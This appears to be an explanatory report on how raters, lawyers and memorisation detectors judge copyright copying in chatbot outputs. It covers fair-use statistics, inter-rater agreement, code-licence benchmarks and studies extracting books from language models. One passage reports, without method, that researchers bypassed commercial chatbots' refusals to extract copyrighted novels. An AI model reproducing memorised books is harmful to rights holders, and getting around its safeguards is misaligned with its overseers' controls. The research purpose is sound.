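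Higgins, Lin and Evans report in *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts* (2016) that journal editors used to find copied text largely by chance. They ran 399 manuscripts submitted to a genetics journal through matching software, and Higgins then judged the highlighted text. Sixty-six manuscripts, or 17%, contained at least one sentence that was mostly copied. The journal had rejected 57 of these for other reasons, and 37 of the 57 later appeared elsewhere, nearly all with almost the same text. Editors at the other journals may have missed the copying or accepted it, so this doesn't measure how well editors spot copying by reading.

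The timings are more useful for thinking about raters. Even with the matches highlighted, Higgins needed an average of 5.9 minutes for a manuscript with copying and one minute for one without. At least in oncology, most journals no longer rely on editors to notice copying. *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism?* found that 207 of 241 journals say they use similarity software or some other check.

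Plagiarism also isn't the same as infringement. Just over half of the manuscripts with copied text in the genetics study reused their authors' own earlier papers. Someone who passes off a page of *To the Lighthouse* as their own commits plagiarism but no longer infringes copyright in the United States. Printing an entire new song may infringe copyright even with a perfect citation. These studies therefore provide evidence about noticing copied text, but little about judging whether the copying is lawful.

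*Online Plagiarism Training Falls Short in Biology Classrooms* surveyed 173 undergraduates and found that a homework assignment made students much better at telling plagiarism from properly quoted and paraphrased text. Similar exercises might help raters apply a company's rules, but wouldn't help them recognise a song they had never heard.

### Why code is harder

An identical short function in two programs is weaker evidence of copying than ten identical lines in two novels, because two programmers can easily write the same function independently by solving the same problem in the obvious way.

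Models, too, can write code that closely matches functions they have almost certainly never seen. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked WizardCoder, a model with public training data, to complete such functions. Its versions were usually quite different from the originals, but a few reached the maximum similarity score. A rater who finds an exact match for a simple function online therefore hasn't shown that the model copied it.

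Proof that code was copied doesn't show whether the copying was lawful. Open-source licences allow reuse under varying conditions. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 require things like an attribution notice and a statement of changes. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require software that builds on the code to carry the same licence, which a company selling closed software will usually want to avoid. Xu and colleagues criticise *CodeIPPrompt*, an earlier benchmark, for assuming that models shouldn't output licensed code at all. A rater told to "flag licensed code" would make the same mistake.

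Looking up the licence may not help. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that near-identical snippets can exist under different licences, and that automatic licence detectors produce both false positives and false negatives. A rater could find the same function in three projects with three different licences and not know which one the model learned from. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) leaves checking for infringement to the user of a coding assistant, but the user, like the rater, sees only the function itself.

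### How LiCoEval defined a striking similarity

Xu and colleagues wanted a version of the American rule on striking similarity that a computer could apply to code. They took 10,000 Python functions from WizardCoder's training data and 10,000 from elsewhere, after removing anything that resembled the training data. For each function, they gave the model the surrounding information, including the function's name and description, and asked it to write the body. They then looked for features that separated the two groups, and settled on four conditions:

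- the original function body has more than 10 lines
- its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the possible paths through the code, is above 3
- the output scores above 0.6 out of 1 on at least one of three measures of text similarity
- at least one comment, meaning a note that a programmer leaves for human readers, is identical

Comments are especially useful evidence of copying because programmers can word them however they like. In the first round, 24 outputs met all four conditions, and all came from functions in the training data. In a second round with new functions and another model, 33 outputs met the conditions, again all from the training data.

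The researchers then showed those 33 outputs, each beside its original, to five experienced developers and three lawyers who specialise in software. The reviewers didn't know where the code came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33 pairs, citing matching variable names, comments, layout and odd punctuation.

All 33 pairs had already met the standard, so a reviewer who said "copied" every time would have scored 33. The test included no pairs that fell short of the standard, so it can't show how well the reviewers told copies from coincidences. The reviewers also had the original in front of them, which a rater does not.

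The standard is deliberately strict, and Xu and colleagues concede that it may miss many copies. For instance, it would exclude the rangeCheck function from Oracle's lawsuit because the function is too short.

### Whether models could name the licence

The benchmark contains 4,187 functions from widely reused files with clear licences. Whenever a model's output met the standard, the researchers asked the model which licence applied. They tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

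Depending on the model, between 0% and 2.17% of outputs were strikingly similar to the original. GPT-4o produced 47 such outputs and named the right licence for 74% of them, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 produced 37 and got none right. Across all the models, only 25 of the similar outputs came from copyleft code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right licence for two of those, and the other models for none.

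Even GPT-4o's score may not show that it can identify licences. It gave the right licence for 85% of the permissively licensed code and none of the copyleft code. A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would have done about as well, because that licence covers 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions of copyleft copying, but guessing would produce much the same pattern. Either way, a rater shouldn't treat a model's answer about a licence as evidence.

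Later work has mostly measured similarity. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that 3.35% of the Java methods ChatGPT wrote scored above 0.7 for maximum similarity to copyleft code. Some of those could be coincidences, since WizardCoder also produced code similar to functions it had never seen. Goni (2025), in *LLM generated code and open source license compliance*, describes LiCoEval's findings as limited in scope and uses SCANOSS, a source code comparison platform, to look for similar code. In September 2026, *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* still cited LiCoEval for the finding that models often omit licence information. No newer benchmark seems to have repeated the licence test on current models.

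### Four passages in the queue

Suppose four replies each contain a copied passage with no quotation marks or source. The estimates below are inferences from the studies above, since nobody has run this test with raters.

Raters who rely on memory to spot copied text may flag many harmless outputs, because the lines people know best are often old or short enough to quote lawfully. For example, if a model opens a story with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", many raters would recognise Jane Austen immediately, and the rest could find the source with a search, but *Pride and Prejudice* has been out of copyright for generations.

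In another case, the user asked for a new song about a lighthouse keeper, and the model returned a verse from a little-known 1994 album. The reply looks like what the user asked for, so the rater has no reason to search. A search for a distinctive line would probably find the song if a lyrics site has it and the model hasn't altered that line. A rater would plausibly catch the copying only if the company told raters to search for a line from every song, suspicious or not. The Penn State results are the best evidence for such a rule.

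A paragraph from a paywalled newspaper, like those at issue in the *New York Times* lawsuit that Foong describes, is even harder to recognise because it reads like any competent chatbot answer. A conscientious rater might check the facts, find them confirmed by other news sites, and give the reply a higher score for accuracy. A search for the exact words might lead to the article, but the paywall could hide the matching paragraph. Most raters would probably miss the copying unless the model had left in a phrase like "told this newspaper".

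A rater is least likely to catch the copyleft function. If the rater runs the code, it will probably work, because other programmers have used and corrected it for years, and that is a good reason to prefer it. The best clue would be a leftover comment, an author's initials or a peculiar variable name. Xu's reviewers noticed details like those with the original beside them. A rater who can program might search for such a detail and find the function in a public project, but would still need to check whether the function originated there or was copied from somewhere else, under another licence.

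## What non-lawyers know about exceptions, and how far experts agree

A rater who has traced a passage to its source still has to decide whether an exception allows the copying. Most people have some ideas about these exceptions, often picked up from strangers online. A copyright lawyer would know the rules better, but two lawyers might disagree about a particular output. A developer who wants to grade raters against a lawyer's answers needs to know how much lawyers disagree.

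### Credit, profit and school

Fiesler (2015), in *The Role of Copyright in Online Creative Communities*, interviewed eleven people in the United States who make art, stories and videos out of other people's books, films and shows. They deal with copyright all the time, so they have more reason than most to learn the rules. Nine knew fair use by name, and the other two had a sense that an exception like it existed.

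Their mistakes were similar whether they wrote, drew or edited video. Nine thought there was a blanket exemption for education, when an educational purpose is only one of several considerations. Eight implied that the most important question was whether anyone made money. They also repeatedly mentioned credit, as if naming the source helped to make a use fair, although attribution isn't one of the four factors in American fair use law.

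The interviewees had no common rule on length, not even the popular but false one that copying up to a certain number of words or seconds is safe. Seven could say vaguely that a new work has to differ from the original, but they disagreed about how much, and many couldn't guess.

The sample was only eleven people, and six of them heard about the study from other participants. Fan communities also have strong customs about giving credit and not selling fan fiction, so some of these errors may come from mistaking custom for law. But other studies found similar confusion. Aufderheide, Jaszi and Brown, whose 2007 work Fiesler cites, studied college students who upload videos. Three quarters believed that fair use let them use copyrighted material, and none could describe the doctrine accurately. Fiesler also cites studies that found misunderstandings among documentary filmmakers and librarians,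 who might be expected to know more.

Non-lawyers can be too cautious about using copyrighted material or not cautious enough. Nearly half of the students in the 2007 study said they never used it, some of them for fear of getting into trouble. Rife, who surveyed 334 American students and teachers who write for the web, found less of this fear than one might expect. A pool of raters could easily include both nervous and carefree people.

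Asking other people online doesn't help much. *Understanding Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities* (Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman, 2015) analysed 339 copyright discussions from eight websites for art, music, video and writing. Only five mentioned the law of any country other than the United States. An earlier paper on such discussions, *I Am Not a Lawyer* (Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman, 2014), describes people with little legal knowledge answering each other's complex legal questions. On Ravelry, a site for knitters, one simple question led to more than 80 posts and ended with advice to consult a lawyer.

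A rater with these beliefs would probably accept the student's eight lines of lyrics because they are for an essay. A lawyer might accept them too, after considering how much the reply quotes and why. If a teacher asked the chatbot for the complete lyrics to print in a school newsletter, the rater would probably accept that as well, but the lawyer probably wouldn't. On a test made up of cases like the essay, the rater would get full marks despite using a false rule.

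The belief about credit is harder to classify as an error. It is wrong about American fair use, but naming the source is normally a condition of the British and EU quotation exceptions, and many open-source licences require it for code. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Bruckman (2019)*, a summary of later research on fan communities, describes attribution as strongly entrenched there despite having no legal basis in the US. It also reports a belief that non-commercial uses are always fair. A rater who holds both beliefs would judge some cases correctly under Irish law but get the same cases wrong under US law.

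### How often judges disagree

The largest count of American fair use decisions comes from Beebe (2020), who analysed 579 federal opinions from 435 cases between 1978 and 2019. About 40% found fair use. Of the four factors, the effect on the original's market correlated most strongly with the overall result. The remixers were therefore close when they thought about money, but they mostly considered the copier's earnings instead of the owner's potential losses.

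Fair use has a reputation for being unpredictable. In *Litigating Fair Use*, the litigator Cendali points to famous cases in which a trial judge wrote a compelling opinion and an appeals court then reached the opposite result in an equally confident one. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google, for example, a jury found fair use, an appeals court rejected that finding, and the Supreme Court then ruled that the use was fair.

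Beebe's figures are less dramatic. Of 115 majority opinions on fair use from appeals courts, 36 (31.3%) reversed the trial court and 13 (11.3%) drew a dissent. Beebe considers both rates ordinary for federal civil cases. Both were lower after 2005, but the numbers are small enough that the decline could be chance.

A reversal is roughly like a second expert labeling the same case differently. But the 31.3% reversal rate isn't a good estimate of how often two lawyers would disagree about a chatbot's output, because appeals contain more hard cases than a rater's queue would. On the other hand, appeal judges read the first judge's reasons before deciding, which probably hides some disagreement. Dissent rates probably hide some too, because the judges on a panel discuss the case with each other.

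The outcome may also depend on the judge. Beebe found no relation between a judge's politics and findings of fair use, but male judges found fair use in 43.1% of their opinions and female judges in 28.2%. Beebe can't explain the gap. The men and women decided different cases, so the gap doesn't show that they would have disagreed about the same one.

American judges acknowledge that reasonable people can differ about fair use. In *Judges Playing Jury*, Snow objects that they still decide it themselves as a question of law, even though juries routinely decided it for two centuries. If Snow is right that fair use questions are highly subjective, a law degree may help more with knowing what to consider than with reaching the final verdict.

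Courts' tests for substantial similarity look even less consistent. In *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, Asay (2022) coded a random sample of 1,005 opinions, which came from 974 cases according to Jotwell. To decide whether a defendant had taken too much, judges most often used the ordinary observer's reaction, but only 28% of opinions applied this test. Nearly 24% clearly applied no test. Among the opinions that applied a test, about 65% combined two or more, and a few used seven or eight.

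Some of this variety is only in the wording. Asay, for example, counted "ordinary observer" and "reasonable observer" as separate tests because it isn't always clear that judges mean the same thing by them. Copyright Evidence's *Lippman (2013)* describes an earlier count of appeal decisions. It reports that 54.7% used the ordinary observer test and that the owner's chances didn't depend on which test the court used. Copyright Evidence's *Rogers (2013)* reports that owners won substantially more often in the Second and Ninth Circuits than in other regional courts of appeals. Different courts get different cases, so neither result settles how much the choice of test matters.

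Some judges also conclude that a defendant copied too much because the defendant clearly copied, although these are separate questions. Asay found this mistake in court opinions, so legal training evidently doesn't prevent it completely. The picture experiments suggested that lay participants do something similar when they learn that one image is a copy of another.

Asay also found that defendants won overwhelmingly when judges discussed the limits of copyright, such as the rule that nobody owns an idea. When judges didn't discuss them, owners won about as often as defendants had in the other cases. Judges may discuss those limits more in cases that defendants would have won anyway. But if discussing them changes how judges see a case, a question on a rating form about which parts are unprotected might change raters' answers too. A developer could test that cheaply.

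### Lawyers judging the same work

These counts don't measure how often experts agree when they judge the same facts separately. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which, say, a dozen copyright lawyers label the same hundred outputs without conferring. The three software lawyers who reviewed code for Xu and colleagues agreed almost unanimously, but they were deciding whether someone had copied the code, not whether the copying was lawful. The best recent measurements of agreement on legal judgements come from outside copyright.

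Researchers often report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two lawyers each flag 10 of the same 100 outputs, and 5 of the flags coincide. They agree on 90 outputs, but people who flagged 10 each at random would agree on about 82, so:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

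The difference between 90% and 0.44 matters for copyright because most outputs in an ordinary queue contain nothing copied, so two people can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about half of their flags. When Fiesler and a colleague sorted forum posts by topic, they agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement, but identifying a post's topic is much easier than deciding whether a use is fair.

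Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, measured how far experts agreed when grading answers to law exams from the University of Zurich. Three experts separately graded 50 answers from 0 to 10. All had a Swiss master's degree in law and had finished or were working on a doctorate. Their grades had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.49. Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but under a common convention 0.49 is moderate.

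The correlation is higher partly because it isn't affected by how strict each grader is. If one expert gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the weighted kappa is only 0.57. Some of the disagreement in Zurich may therefore have been about strictness, which more practice with shared examples could reduce. Strictness still matters if a developer uses a pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, the second answer would pass with one expert and fail with the other.

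Exam answers are probably easier to grade than copyright disputes. Professors wrote model answers for the Zurich questions, but graders have no model answer for whether eight lines of a song are too many to copy.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested whether the form of the question affects how well lawyers judge. They took 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as summarising a court order or revising a contract clause, and had a language model write answers at three levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. On some tasks they scored each answer against a detailed checklist, or rubric, and on others they picked the better of two answers.

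| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first comparison is less impressive than the second because guessing would give 50%. A lawyer's choice matched the other lawyers' majority choice only 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers, which would lower agreement somewhat.

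Pooling the choices explains most of the difference between a modest 66.9% and a correlation of 0.908. There were about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of picking the better answer and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

But pooling doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares. The better answers in this study were usually longer, and the lawyers may have preferred them for their length. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. They note that a thorough legal answer may need to be long, so preferring longer answers isn't necessarily bias.

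Shared mistakes would be an even bigger problem with untrained raters. If nine in eleven believe that education is exempt, as in Fiesler's interviews, a majority vote will almost always be wrong, and adding more raters would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A lawyer would help most here, because lawyers know there is no blanket exemption, even if they would disagree with each other about the eight lines.

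It is too early to abandon checklists on this evidence. The study's rubrics covered the quality of long legal documents, and about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A copyright checklist could use plainer questions, such as whether the reply names the songwriter. Even if lawyers could quickly rank replies by comparing them, someone would still have to set the cut-off for infringement.

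Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. At that rate, having lawyers judge a test set of a few hundred outputs is quite affordable, though far too expensive for every output.

### Marking a rater when the experts split

Suppose a large panel of copyright lawyers judges 100 outputs. They all agree on 60, which include responses to requests for a whole song and replies that copy nothing. They split 70 to 30 on the other 40, such as the student's essay. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a rater's score depends on the experts.

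A rater who always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen lawyer on 88 of the 100 outputs (all 60 easy ones and 28 of the other 40). That is the highest score anyone could get, however much law they knew. Two randomly chosen lawyers would match each other on only about 83. A rater who scored 75 would be 13 short of the maximum and 8 short of a typical lawyer, but some of the 25 mismatches would reflect disagreement among the lawyers rather than mistakes by the rater.

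The same arithmetic helps explain an odd result in the Zurich study. Fan and colleagues compared each expert with a panel of three language models on which came closer to the average of the other two experts. The models were closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. They could do this without knowing more law than the experts, because a grader with fewer quirks tends to land nearer the average, just as the rater who follows the majority beats the individual lawyers. In a further check, the largest gaps between models and people came on answers that the people disagreed about.

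Courts do eventually give one answer, because they have to decide for somebody, but they do so after hearing evidence and argument that nobody will produce for an ordinary chatbot reply, and a higher court may reverse the decision. A company can also set its own rule, as OpenAI did for complete song lyrics, but raters' scores then no longer measure whether they can recognise infringement.

A developer testing for infringement would do better to record how the experts split than to reduce their answers to one label. If 70% of lawyers would excuse an output, the developer could check whether about 70% of raters excuse it too. Outputs on which all the lawyers agree need a separate score, because a wrong answer there is the rater's error. The developer should also ask raters for their reasons, because someone who wrongly thinks schoolwork is exempt can still give the right answer about the student's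 essay.

All of this requires several lawyers to label each output. With only one lawyer, the label on the student's eight lines would look as certain as the label on a request for the whole song.

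## What memorisation detectors measure

Software can check whether eight lines quoted in an essay match a published song, because that is a question of fact. Copyright lawyers can still disagree about whether the essay may quote them. A program can match songs that a rater has never heard, and it can check a reply against millions of texts faster than a rater can search for one phrase. At least one company already does this on a live system. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply instead of reciting a book, with a notice that gave the book's title.

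A memorisation detector measures how much of an output matches known text. The result depends heavily on which texts the detector checks against and how short or imperfect a match it accepts.

### How the matching works

A detector can only match text in its reference corpus, the works its owner has gathered for comparison. Before comparing texts, the software usually removes differences that don't matter, such as capitalisation, and splits the text into words or tokens. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of one.

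Whether a search finds a match depends on which texts are searched and how strictly they are compared. Liu and colleagues took the longest passages that several models had reproduced from 81 books and searched for them in two collections of web pages totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages had no exact match, although 80 of the 81 books were in at least one of two well-known pirate libraries. Among passages longer than 150 words, about 90% had no exact match, but only roughly 13% had no match when the researchers ignored case and punctuation.

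The simplest way to compare texts is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Suppose two lines of the student's song are "I parked outside your house again / and watched the kitchen light". These eleven words contain seven five-word runs, and the detector looks up each one in an index of every five-word run in the corpus. If the model wrote "tonight" instead of "again", only the first and last of the seven would still match.

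Another measure is the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of words that two texts share. Because "tonight" falls in the middle of these lines, that run is only five words.

Edit distance copes better with small changes. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, so here it is 1. The software calculates it by filling in a table:

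D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the output and the first j words of the original. It is the smallest total that can be reached by deleting, inserting and pairing words. Each deletion or insertion adds 1, and each pairing adds 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. If the model left out only the word "again", the distance would be 1, whereas a method that compared the texts position by position would count every word after the gap as wrong.

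### When every tenth word is different

Suppose a model reproduces an 80-word passage but replaces every tenth word. The other 72 words, or 90%, are the same and in the same order, and anyone who compared the two versions would call one a copy. But no unbroken run of matching words is longer than nine, so a detector that requires ten identical words in a row finds nothing.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, solve this problem by joining up the fragments. Their program compares an output with a whole book in five steps:

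1. Find the longest run of words that the two texts share, then search the text on either side of it in the same way, and so on.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two unmatched words separate them in each text, and the two gaps differ by no more than one word.
3. Discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps differ by no more than three.
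5. Discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words.

Words in the gaps never count as matches. The program adds up the matching words in the blocks that remain (m) and divides by the number of words in the book (|B|):

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

The methods give very different results for the 80-word passage:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact runs of at least 37 words | No match, because the longest run has 9 words |
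| Exact runs of at least 5 words | 72 of the 80 words match |
| Edit distance | 8 replacements, or 10% of the words |
| Ahmed and colleagues, steps 1 to 3 | One block with 72 matching words |
| Ahmed and colleagues, steps 4 and 5 | Discarded, because 72 is less than 100 |

So even the program designed for imperfect copies discards this one, though only because it is short. The same pattern over 120 words would leave 108 matching words and pass. Ahmed and colleagues chose a strict minimum to be sure that whatever they counted was memorised text, even if they missed some. The student's eight lines come to about 45 words, so the program would discard them even if every word were right.

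### Why fifty tokens

To show that a model has memorised something, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 words. With a shorter match, the model may have produced the text by chance. If a model had a one-in-two chance of picking each next token of a sentence it had never seen, a generous assumption, it would get ten tokens in a row right about once in a thousand tries, but fifty only about once in a quadrillion.

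Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much difference the length makes. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original text exactly.

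The model correctly predicted the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. The estimated rate for new passages, which it couldn't have memorised, was 1.84%, so nearly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

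A comparison with new text can also show when an output comes largely from the prompt rather than from memorisation. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. It found such a prompt for Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues showed that, on the same model, it also found one for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

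The 50-token minimum suits researchers, who would rather miss some memorisation than claim it wrongly, but it has no legal significance. The eleven words in *Infopaq* fall far below it and could still be protected. The student's eight lines would just pass, but one wrong word in the middle would split them into two runs of about 22 words, and a detector that needs an exact match of 37 words would report nothing. A developer who wants to catch infringing replies could reasonably set a much lower minimum and have a person check the short matches.

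### One reply out of many

The usual test for memorisation checks whether the model's single most likely continuation of a passage matches the original. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this gives only a yes or no for a single query. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a copy for one user and not for another.

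If a model emits a passage with probability p each time it answers a given prompt, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It takes about 300 answers to reach 95%.

A rater usually sees only one answer to a prompt. If the probability that an answer contains the copied passage is p = 0.01, that answer will be clean 99 times out of 100. But if a million users sent the same prompt, about 10,000 of them would get the passage. One clean answer is therefore poor evidence that a prompt is safe, whether a rater or a detector checks it.

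A single answer can fail to reveal text that a model has memorised. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, so the yes-or-no test would have recorded no match. But the probability of the model producing the exact words was 14.3%, or about one answer in seven. The probability of it producing a version within five token edits of the original was at least 71.6%.

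There are too many of those versions to check one by one. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with just two tokens replaced, and measuring a probability of 0.001 reliably by sampling takes about 100,000 answers. The researchers used beam search instead. At each step, the program extends its 20 most probable partial continuations by one token and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the finished versions that are close enough to the original. The total is a minimum, because the search may have dropped some close versions, but the search takes only about as much computation as 20 samples.

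They also tried the different tests on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data. The share that counted as extractable depended on the test:

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most likely continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Any continuation, if the probability is at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test detected less than a quarter as much memorisation as the broadest one. Detection rates for new Wikipedia text stayed close to zero, so coincidence alone does not explain the broadest test's higher count.

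With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages qualified only when the researchers allowed small edits. For 1,289 of them, the exact wording could not appear under the settings they used. Often the only difference was something like a space after a dash, which a detector can easily remove before comparing the texts. Differences in spelling and small changes in syntax are harder to remove.

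### How much of a book comes out

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covered 50 books and 17 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only a short piece of the book. Memorisation varies a lot between models, even those from the same company. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that Llama 2 70B, also from Meta, hadn't memorised the same books to the same extent.

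Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open models lack, so it wasn't clear whether anyone could extract a whole book from one. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. When simply asked to continue the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of it by the strict measure described above. The other two refused at first. After the researchers bypassed their safeguards, one produced nearly the whole book and the other about 4%.

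Harry Potter was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. As expected, they recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. The four systems are now old, and the researchers used different settings for each, so the results don't show which was safest.

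A model can also contain far more of a book than anyone could extract from the model. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. After removing older text quoted in the newer books, they counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the corresponding newer book. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

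Some of those probabilities were tiny. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear with 95% certainty. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that would appear falls to 12.3% word for word, or 18.7% with small edits allowed. Raters will therefore never see most of what a model has memorised.

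### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu and colleagues reported much higher figures for commercial models. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on some authors' books, then gave them plot summaries of other books. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by the study's main measure, and the longest single passages exceeded 460 words.

That measure, book memorisation coverage, counts far shorter matches than the measures in the other studies do. The researchers collected 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book. They marked every word of the book that fell within a run of five or more words shared with any of those outputs, ignoring five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt. The score is the percentage of the book's words that were marked.

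Cooper objected to this in September 2026, after people involved in copyright lawsuits began asking about the paper. Five words are too few to show memorisation, because a competent model can easily write "two cups on the table" without having read the book. The model also has many chances to produce such a match, because its outputs total about a hundred times the book's length. In 24 of the paper's 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20% to 51%, but no matching passage was longer than 20 words.

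Cooper also thinks the summaries may have revealed some of the text. In an invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match the book. All eight words count as memorised, because the summary contains no five-word run from the sentence for the software to remove.

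Cooper isn't neutral, having co-written most of the other book studies described here, which use stricter measures. But anyone can check these two objections against the published method, and Cooper accepts that the long passages are real.

Liu and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply, but the current version of their paper includes the breakdown by length that Cooper had said was missing. A table shows what share of the covered words came from runs of each length, with separate figures for further training on the same author's books and on a different author's.

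| Length of matching run | Different author | Same author |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| **Average coverage of a book** | **48.5%** | **35.2%** |

The table suggests that the average book's coverage does come from short generic matches, although Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that it doesn't. Multiplying the shares by the average coverage shows that, in the first column, runs of at least 50 words account for only about 3% of a book, and runs of at least 20 words for about 6%. A 37-word minimum would give a figure between those two, instead of 48.5%. But some books have far more long matches. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, which is hard to explain as anything but memorisation.

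The paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Average coverage was 11.1% when a book was compared with outputs written for an unrelated book, so chance overlap of this kind can't explain most of the 35% or 48%. But the prompts for those outputs summarised the unrelated book, so the comparison can't show how much of the coverage comes from including a summary of the right book in the prompt.

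Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how closely a summary overlapped with its excerpt and the length of the longest match the models produced. This is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long passages. It is much weaker evidence that they don't explain the runs of five to nine words, which make up most of the coverage and which Cooper thinks a model could assemble from a summary.

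All 81 books in the study came out before the models' cutoff dates. A better test would be to run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, as Cooper suggests, which would measure coincidence and leakage together. Until someone does that, the long passages are the most reliable results. They show that the models had memorised large parts of some popular books, but not that the models could reproduce half of an average book.

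### What a match proves

A long match is strong evidence that the text was in the model's training data, unless the user put it in the prompt or the chatbot fetched it from the web. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* quotes the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini as saying that for a large and unique enough passage, the only possible explanation is that the model has stored it. The Munich court drew a similar conclusion about Suno's melodies.

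A match doesn't always identify the right source, however. One of the newer books in the first-principles study was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a *Hunger Games* novel. The model appeared to have memorised parts of it because the novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A detector whose corpus included the novel but not the poem would attribute Poe's lines to Suzanne Collins.

That error matters because anyone may copy Poe. A perfect match with *The Great Gatsby* also raises no copyright problem in the United States, where the novel is in the public domain. A developer could prevent many false alarms by recording the copyright status of every work in the corpus. But the software would still raise false alarms when it matched old quotations, bare facts and stock phrases inside newer works.

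Detectors are much better than raters at measuring how much a model copied, but they can't determine whether it copied too much. Grok 3 reproduced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which is only 1.3% of the book. A court might well care more about the word count than the percentage.

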